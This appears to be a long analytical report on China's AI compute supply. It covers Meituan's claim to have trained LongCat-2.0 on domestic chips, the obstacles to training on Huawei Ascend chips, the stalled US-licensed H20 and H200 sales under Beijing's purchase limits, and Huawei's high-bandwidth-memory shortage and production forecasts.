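The most important of these claims is Meituan's. The food delivery company said it had trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan describes the model as having 1.6 trillion parameters, with about 48 billion active. Meituan's documentation for the model, *LongCat-2.0*, doesn't give the number of chips or name their manufacturer. It mentions "AI ASIC superpods" (linked groups of specialised AI chips) and "millions of accelerator-days" of work on more than 35 trillion tokens.

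Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether the claim was plausible. They calculated that the run needed about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as V4-Pro, and that 50,000 older Ascend chips could have finished it in about 33 days. They assumed 30% utilisation and allowed for time lost to failures. The result fits Meituan's account. But the 30% figure comes from Huawei's report on its own Pangu training run, and Huawei probably supplied Meituan's chips, so the check is not fully independent.

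The identity of the chips is also a guess. Meituan said each accelerator had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham concluded that it was probably Huawei's older 910B, with 64 gigabytes. xyzlabs reports in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that others have inferred the 910C, which contains two pieces of silicon with 64 gigabytes each. The 910C would fit Meituan's description if the company counted each piece as one accelerator, but then its 50,000 accelerators would be only 25,000 910C chips.

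Anyone can download LongCat-2.0 and test its abilities. In Meituan's own tests, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, slightly above GPT-5.5 and well below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2%. On GPQA-diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 88.9%, compared with 93.6% for GPT-5.5. Independent benchmarks place it lower, near smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Outsiders cannot determine from the finished model which chips were used to train it.

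Huawei reported training a 718-billion-parameter version of its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Huawei sells these chips, so it has an interest in reporting good results. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that a smaller model, Pangu Pro, closely resembled one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If so, Huawei may have adapted an existing model instead of training its own from the start. Huawei denied the claim.

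Zhipu has made a narrower claim, telling the public that it trained an image generator entirely on Huawei chips, eNCA reports. Image generators usually need far less compute than leading language models, so the case shows that Zhipu can use the hardware but is only weak evidence that it could train its flagship GLM models that way.

### Why training on Ascend chips is hard

Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have done well in inference but struggle with training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Huawei Ascends in inference and eight to ten in large-scale training. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory speed, which matters more for inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that an Ascend 910C could generate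 1,943 tokens a second with a DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850. The conditions differed, so the two chips are roughly level at best.

Hardware failures also disrupt inference less than training. If one group of chips breaks down during inference, copies of the model on other chips keep running, whereas one failed machine in a large training run can hold up thousands of others.

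Software is a large part of the problem. A chip runs a model as many small programs called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's CUDA software has been available since 2007, and developers have written fast CUDA kernels for almost everything. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and has fewer users, so a developer with a new model design often has to write its own kernels. Meituan acknowledged in a blog post quoted on Hacker News that the software community around its chips was "still less developed" than Nvidia's.

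*SLAI T-Rex* reports how much software improvements sped up a Shenzhen team's post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Huawei Ascend 910Cs. The team used at least 1,000 of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. With publicly available software settings, utilisation was only 11.67%. The team raised it to 34.22% by changing how the chips divided the work and rewriting slow kernels, partly with an AI agent it built for the purpose. A job that would take 30 days with the improved software would take 88 with the original.

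The timings show that ordinary matrix multiplication already ran well, with the matrix units busy more than 90% of the time. The main problem in the computing itself was DeepSeek's sparse attention, which computes attention over only selected parts of a long text. It took about a quarter of the computing time, most of it spent moving scattered data. Developers using Nvidia chips had fast kernels for this design from the start because DeepSeek wrote them.

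Communication took up 52% of the time that chips were active. Traffic between experts made up only about a seventh of that, because the links within Huawei's 384-chip system are fast. Most of the delay came from chips combining partial results and passing data from one stage of the model to the next. Fast links within a system do not remove these delays, and a larger run must also connect many such systems.

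A cluster of 1,000 chips is too small to test the other major difficulty, which is that failures become more frequent as clusters grow. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 would have about one interruption an hour. If the developer lost 20 minutes each time while it found the fault and reloaded a saved copy of the model, the chips would do useful work only two-thirds of the time. Less reliable chips or slower recovery would quickly make the run impractical. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that LongCat-2.0's cluster made progress 40% to 75% of the time.

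Some faults damage the model without stopping the run or giving any warning. For example, a chip can flip a bit in memory and feed a wrong number into the calculation. Meituan guards against this with deterministic computation, in which the same inputs always produce exactly the same result, so engineers can repeat a step and find the faulty chip. It had already used the technique for an earlier model, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier version of LongCat-2.0 during training. It has not published the failure rate, the utilisation or the length of the run, which would show how much extra computing time that stability required.

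### Did DeepSeek show that the controls have failed?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* claims that export controls "cannot completely prevent the targeted countries" from building models near the frontier, and DeepSeek's V3 supports this. Many commentators went further and concluded from DeepSeek's success that the controls had failed. But V3 provides little evidence about how well the later controls work, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the first rules had allowed.

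V3 does show how hard it is to keep a country below a fixed level of capability. It was trained on 2,048 chips, about as many as the largest order one smuggling vendor described to the New York Times. Even the 758 H100s that Chinese companies are still allowed to rent abroad without a licence would be enough to repeat V3's training in about five months. A control strict enough to prevent that would cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

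The usual reply about the race at the frontier is that the leaders can also adopt DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek published them, and its mixture-of-experts design built on earlier work at Google. If both a leader and a follower adopt the methods, a leader with ten times the follower's compute keeps that advantage.

This reply is mostly right, but it treats the two sides as more alike than they are. Hiding communication helps a developer with slow links more than one with fast links, so the leaders can't get all of DeepSeek's gain. But American companies have an advantage in information. They can read DeepSeek's papers while keeping many of their own methods secret, and DeepSeek can learn about those methods only indirectly, for example through distillation.

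Chips still seem to hold DeepSeek back. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company estimates that it is about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, even after major gains in efficiency. V4-Pro's pretraining also used little compute by current standards. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30% utilisation could do 24 times as much computation.

Moving to Chinese chips would reduce DeepSeek's exposure to US rules but make training much slower. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips would need about 49 days, and possibly as many as 146, to pretrain a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five days. A state could accept this disadvantage more easily than a company could, at least for an important model, if it could get enough chips.

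The next test is V5, which DeepSeek plans to train on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), citing a Chinese newspaper's industry sources. The Ascend 950 supports DeepSeek's 8-bit format, which should remove one of the obstacles with the 910C. DeepSeek will still have to keep tens of thousands of new chips working together for weeks, which it could not do with R2.

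## Licensed Nvidia sales and Beijing's limits on buying

Chinese companies could also have bought some Nvidia chips legally, but Beijing limited their purchases. In 2025 it discouraged them from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed sales, and in 2026 it blocked most of the much faster H200s that Washington had licensed. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, as does the H100.

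| Period | Chip | What held up sales |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | H20 | A US licence requirement |
| From summer 2025 | H20 | Instructions from Beijing to stop buying |
| January to November 2026 | H200 | Chinese import restrictions, slightly relaxed from July |
| From 17 November 2026 | H200 and other licensed Hopper chips | Nvidia's own decision to stop shipping |

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the US limits of October 2023, and it sold well. The company's revenue from China and Hong Kong rose from $10.3 billion in 2023 to $17.1 billion in 2024 (Asianet Newsable, *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*, 2025). The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

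Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the reversal by saying Chinese companies could already get chips at least as good as the H20. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was far ahead of Chinese chips for inference (Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*). They could both be right, because the H20 is much better suited to inference than to training.

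In August 2025 the US government arranged to take a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from chip sales in China, with Nvidia agreeing to hand over 15%. Moolenaar said this gave the government an incentive to grant licences, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). But Beijing soon told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns, which left very little revenue to share. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, but The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that it stopped production. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, the H20 brought in about $50 million, less than a thousandth of Nvidia's revenue.

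### The January 2026 rule on the H200

On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 also qualifies for this review, since its TPP is the same as the H200's, about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed banned.

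An exporter must meet several conditions to get this review. Its total exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. Nvidia could therefore send China one H200 for every two it has sold for use in the United States, a fairly generous cap for a chip launched in 2024. The exports also must not delay any American order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

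An independent US laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users and exclude military ones. If it rents out the chips, it needs BIS approval to share the weights (parameters) of models trained on them with anyone not listed in the licence. Read literally, that would prevent a customer renting the chips from publishing its model's weights, as DeepSeek does.

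The US government also collects 25% on each sale under a separate measure. Chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and they incur a 25% import duty when they enter the US, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

The new policy covers only buyers inside China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in another country, BIS still presumes it will deny the licence.

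### How the H200 sales stalled

Nvidia told clients that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s to China by mid-February 2026, but Beijing had not agreed to the plan. Chinese officials held emergency meetings about the H200 in December 2025, and one proposal would have required companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

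*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that customs officers received orders in January to block the chips. The Chinese government also told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations, where BIS would not license them, so a company could hardly satisfy both governments. Jordamøn's newsletter is a weak source for a secret customs order, but official statements are consistent with it. Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the quantity shipped was "trivial".

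A shortage of American licences does not explain this. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested for export to Chinese companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published these figures in November, and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia told investors in August that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

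Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy some H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Several internet companies then obtained about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If an H200 costs around $30,000, that would pay for at most 80,000.

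Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. This number is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Kessler said in July that very few had reached Hong Kong, so nearly all of them would have had to arrive within about four months. Nvidia's reported sales also cover only a small fraction of them. Nvidia may not count a chip as sold until the customer can take delivery, or the stockpile may be smaller than Reuters' sources believe.

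On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). The US government had not withdrawn its permission, and three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect the policy to change (International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*).

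Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China. He returned 11 days later. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

### Why a state may refuse chips that its companies want

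A company can train a better model this year with Nvidia's H200s than with Huawei's Ascend chips. If it buys Ascend chips, it bears the extra cost and delay, while much of the benefit goes to others. Huawei earns money, learns what is wrong with its product and later sells a better chip to everyone, including the buyer's competitors. No single company has much reason to pay for Huawei's progress, but a government that wants an independent chip industry does.

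Quotas are one way to make companies buy Chinese chips. Jordamøn reports that Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. The July guidance also pushed private companies toward domestic suppliers. It let them use Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, but reserved more of the inference market for Chinese suppliers that could already serve it.

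Protecting demand for domestic chips explains Beijing's refusal of H200s better than fear that Washington would cut off supplies again, though Beijing also had good reason for that fear. The United States had stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months, and Chatham House calls Trump's approach "erratic". When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, companies that had planned to use H200s for inference had to revise those plans, an industry analyst told Global Times, a Chinese state-affiliated newspaper. But delivered chips keep working after a ban, so a government that feared one might be expected to stockpile as many as it could.

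Beijing cited security concerns when it discouraged H20 purchases. The Decoder mentions reports that the United States was adding trackers to AI hardware bound for China, and the Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. The worry is therefore reasonable, particularly for military or government data centres. It probably didn't determine Beijing's policy on commercial ones, since Beijing later let leading internet companies import some H200s.

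### What the refusal cost

An H200 counts as about one H100 equivalent (H100e), and an H20 as about 0.15. The 700,000 H20s that Nvidia had promised would have added 105,000 H100e, and the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong bring the total to about 700,000. Epoch AI estimates that chips worth 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If these figures are roughly right, the Chinese government kept out about as much computing power as smugglers had brought in, or about a third of what the country had at the end of 2025.

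The American licence data suggest a similar loss. Subtracting Beijing's reported ceiling of 200,000 chips from the 879,000 approved leaves about 680,000, nearly all of them equivalent to at least one H100. The real loss may be smaller. H200s were scarce because Nvidia had concentrated its production on newer chips, so it might not have been able to fill every order. Beijing could also still admit the chips in Hong Kong, in which case those chips would only have been delayed.

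Even a delay sets developers back when training runs are growing so quickly. Running for 90 days at 30% utilisation, 600,000 H200s could perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 70 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The licences were spread over about ten companies, so no single developer would have had all the chips, but Tencent's 150,000 alone would have made a larger cluster than the Horinger data centre.

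The companies looked for other ways to get Nvidia chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000, or over $110,000 per chip) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Some H200s came in through intermediaries, so the Chinese restrictions helped create a grey market in a chip that Washington was willing to license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that meets US limits, for over $35 billion.

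Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips reduced China's compute in the short run, although a state's power over its companies is usually thought to help it get around export controls. The limits partly achieved what Washington's controls were meant to do. Whether China eventually benefits depends on how many chips Chinese manufacturers can make. If Huawei already sells everything it produces, keeping out H200s raises its prices and profits without giving developers any more chips. Jordamøn reports that bulk orders from ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had pushed up Ascend prices by about 20% in the weeks before May 2026, which suggests that supply was already tight.

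### Reversals in Washington

China got US permission to buy the H200 without having to defeat the export controls. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of a chip with 15% of the H100's speed, and nine months later it offered to license the H200, which matches the H100's speed. Trump has since suggested that Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Such a policy would keep China a few years behind but would not cap its compute at any fixed level.

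Some members of Congress want to take the decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced chips more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for China (The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, both the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, criticised chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This agreement may not last. A year earlier, a proposal to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones was dropped from the final defence bill after Huang met Trump.

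### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argues that the United States is safer if China depends on American chips. Developers who use Nvidia hardware write their software for it, which makes switching expensive, and each sale Nvidia makes may be one that Huawei loses. A complete ban would give Huawei a protected home market where it could grow and improve its products. Kessler made a similar case for the January rule, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

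Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected this reasoning in January 2026. He expects China to develop its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and thinks selling it chips only helps it during the many years this will take. A month earlier, Moolenaar had questioned the evidence for the H200 decision, arguing that Huawei's apparent progress came from parts it had obtained illegally through shell companies and that its next chip would be worse, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. Huang and Amodei both have commercial interests here, since Nvidia wants the Chinese market and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

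Beijing's behaviour suggests that Huang is right that Nvidia's sales threaten Chinese chipmakers but wrong about how Washington can use that threat. The Chinese government apparently agreed that unlimited H200 sales would hurt domestic suppliers, so it limited those sales. It could then take the chips it most needed for training and still reserve demand for Huawei. Huawei's protected home market exists partly because of Beijing's own rules, so it would remain even if the United States chose to sell more chips.

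Earlier sales provide some support for Amodei. Nvidia's revenue from China nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, yet China still launched a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024. This evidence is limited, because the US controls had already given Beijing a reason to spend. Chinese developers do depend on Nvidia, and DeepSeek had to go back to its chips to train its models. But that dependence comes largely from Nvidia's software and developers' years of engineering experience with it, and Chinese companies can also maintain that experience on smuggled chips.

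## Huawei's AI chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei has a larger share of China's AI chip market than any other Chinese designer, and its Ascend series is the country's main substitute for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips together will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships that year.

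The most immediate limit on Huawei's output is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei built most of its recent chips from foreign processors and memory, which it got through front companies or just before US controls took effect. Those stocks are running out. Chinese foundries can probably replace the processors, but Chinese memory makers are only starting to produce HBM.

### What an Ascend chip needs

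The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and eight stacks of HBM. A packaging company mounts them side by side and connects them with thousands of very fine wires. The chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one determines how many chips Huawei can finish:

compute produced = number of chips that the scarcest part allows × performance per chip

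Two million logic dies are enough for 1 million 910Cs. If Huawei had only 4 million HBM stacks, it could finish 500,000 910Cs, and half the dies would stay in storage. Packaging also causes losses. Epoch AI assumes one package in five fails, which wastes the parts inside.

### Logic dies from TSMC

In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Huawei later got around the ban by ordering through front companies. Epoch AI reports that one of them, Sophgo, bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC. Engineers who took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B found that its dies matched those TSMC had officially made for Sophgo. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. TSMC says it followed all the rules, but in mid-2025 it was under investigation and faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

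Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies in this way, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report. The report put 2024 shipments at 507,000 Ascends, mostly 910Bs with one logic die each, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Chips for the two years needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million allowing for packaging losses. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied nearly all of Huawei's output in both years, although SMIC also made some of the dies.

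In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by which time they thought SMIC would have enough capacity to take over. The foundry rule of January 2025 has made it harder to order more from TSMC, but they believe Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and data-centre processors.

### The HBM stockpile

The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung sold 7 million stacks to China between those dates. It had struggled to sell its HBM to Western makers of AI chips, and buyers had known for months that controls were coming. Patel and colleagues put Samsung's total sales to China at 11.4 million stacks and China's total supply at 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

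Epoch AI calculates how much of this was left for 2026. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes (GB), and Epoch assumes that Huawei got 80% of them:

13 million stacks × 16 GB × 80% ≈ 166 million GB

In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. After allowing for failed packages, they used:

(300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 80% ≈ 122 million GB

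The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, again after packaging losses. Huawei can't refill the stockpile legally, so Epoch AI expects it to be gone by the end of 2026.

Smuggling adds some memory, but nobody knows how much. Patel and colleagues found that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with non-functional chips with HBM attached. They thought this trade had stopped after they exposed it in early 2025, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal. Epoch AI still bases its smuggling estimate on unusually high revenue at the two companies. It divides the excess revenue by an assumed price of $15 per GB and estimates that smuggling provides enough HBM for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 newer chips in 2026.

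Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. Some of the extra revenue may come from legal sales. The assumed price may also be too low, because unofficial HBM can cost several times the normal price, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report published by The Standard. At a higher price, the same revenue would mean less memory. But smugglers may also use distributors that this method misses.

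### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI divides Huawei's production by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

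(The H100e figures for each row follow from the chips' peak speeds and add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total. The 910C row includes memory that Huawei saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025.)

Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and Nvidia's chips are nearly seven times as powerful on average, so it produces about 25 times as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share rises to only 6%.

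About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign HBM, but they provide more than 40% of the total compute from that year's chips. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14%. Huawei will have to replace the foreign HBM in 2027 just to keep its output steady.

The new Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C, at about 0.5 H100e instead of 0.76. The Council on Foreign Relations suspects that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers. Epoch AI also points to manufacturing difficulties, which favour smaller dies. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while those of the 910C measured about 665. A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect, and Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. The 950 also has better support for low-precision arithmetic, so a 16-bit comparison understates its performance on many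 AI tasks.

The memory in the 950PR is another compromise. It can supply 1.6 terabytes of data a second, half as much as the memory in the 910C. Huawei intends the chip for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer, because the chip can process many tokens of the prompt at once and so does a lot of computation with each piece of data it fetches. During generation, the model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each one. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles generation better. The evidence that the 950PR has no HBM is indirect, and includes a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

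This design let Huawei make more chips than some analysts expected. Patel and colleagues had forecast fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 unless China got more foreign HBM. They thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei found a use for it in half of its chips. The 950PR still does not solve the shortage for training or generating answers, which both need faster memory.

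The memory shortage has made Huawei's chips more expensive. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the chip would offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. At the quoted price, it offers about half as much as the B300. Chinese companies may still accept this, because they can't legally import a B300.

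### China's attempt to make HBM

China's best hope for more HBM is CXMT, which already makes large quantities of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. The Standard reports that CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. HBM consists of DRAM dies stacked eight or twelve layers high, with vertical electrical connections through them. A single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 90% chance of being good, only 43% of eight-layer stacks and 28% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

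CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of memory that Nvidia's H200 uses, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters' sources said in October 2026 that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix of South Korea. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Samsung had already sent customers samples of HBM4E, so CXMT was at least one generation behind.

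CXMT is starting production with a yield of 25%, lower than a company would normally accept, because Chinese chip designers need the memory and have few alternatives. The controls have raised the price of HBM in China so much that even an inefficient producer can find customers. Production should also help CXMT find its mistakes. If it raised its yield to 70%, it would almost triple its output without processing more silicon.

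Downing reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that, as of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and Huawei had not named the supplier of the HBM it was shipping. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high, because those chips would need about a million stacks. Without them, Huawei's output for the year would fall only slightly, from just under 4% of Nvidia's to just over 3%.

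CXMT also has room to expand. Patel and colleagues write that it stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it. As of September 2025, the United States had not done so, and CXMT could buy leading equipment for HBM's vertical connections from Japan. Patel and colleagues calculate that once CXMT has converted its production lines, less than half of China's DRAM capacity could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year.

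Huawei is also designing its own HBM. UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface* reports that the company plans to present a version with twice as many data connections as the HBM4 standard. The presentation is planned for a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the pin density of the South Korean chips now in mass production. More connections could make up for slower memory dies, but nobody outside Huawei knows whether a factory could make the design at a reasonable cost.

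### Why more memory would not close the gap

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei. The forecast builds on one from SemiAnalysis, in which CXMT processes 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers grow, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

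The cause of the gap changes over these two years:

| Nvidia's advantage over Ascends with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute | about 200-fold | about 100-fold |

By 2028 China has much more memory, but Nvidia gets nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would have eleven times its domestic supply, about as much as Nvidia. Yet its output would rise to only 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's.

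The scenario is also implausible. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will buy 44% of the world's HBM in 2028, so Huawei would have to smuggle about 40%. That would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, and several times as much at the prices reported in China. A government might be able to pay that, but manufacturers or distributors would also have to lose track of a huge part of world production.

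Part of the shift in the table comes from Epoch AI's guess that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will have 256 GB of memory. Early reports said it would have a terabyte, but Nvidia is considering much less because it faces a memory shortage too. If Nvidia uses more than 256 GB, its advantage per gigabyte will be smaller and it will be able to make fewer chips. Huawei could also put less memory with each unit of compute, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC, and the supply of those dies might become the new bottleneck.

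Huawei's plans for faster chips face the same problem. The company wants the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement must therefore come from putting more silicon into each package, which uses more wafers and makes each packaging failure more expensive. The 970 would roughly match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 came out.

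Huawei has since brought part of this plan forward. Its 960DT should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that the 960 series is three quarters ahead of schedule and twice as fast as its predecessor. Epoch AI had calculated that in 2027 Nvidia's best chip, the Rubin, would be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. An early 960 with twice the speed would halve that gap to about nine times, but it would not provide more memory. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that it couldn't keep up with demand.

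Epoch AI also describes an optimistic case for 2030. China would process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above an existing estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM capacity of late 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. This calculation is very rough, partly because it assumes Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications the company has not published.

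Huawei produces only a small fraction as much compute as Nvidia, but that doesn't rule out a large training run. Its 2026 production alone is equivalent to about eleven Horinger data centres, and 12 million H100e would be equivalent to about 150.

### How the estimates compare

The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans put it at 300,000 to 400,000.

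| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | under 3% |
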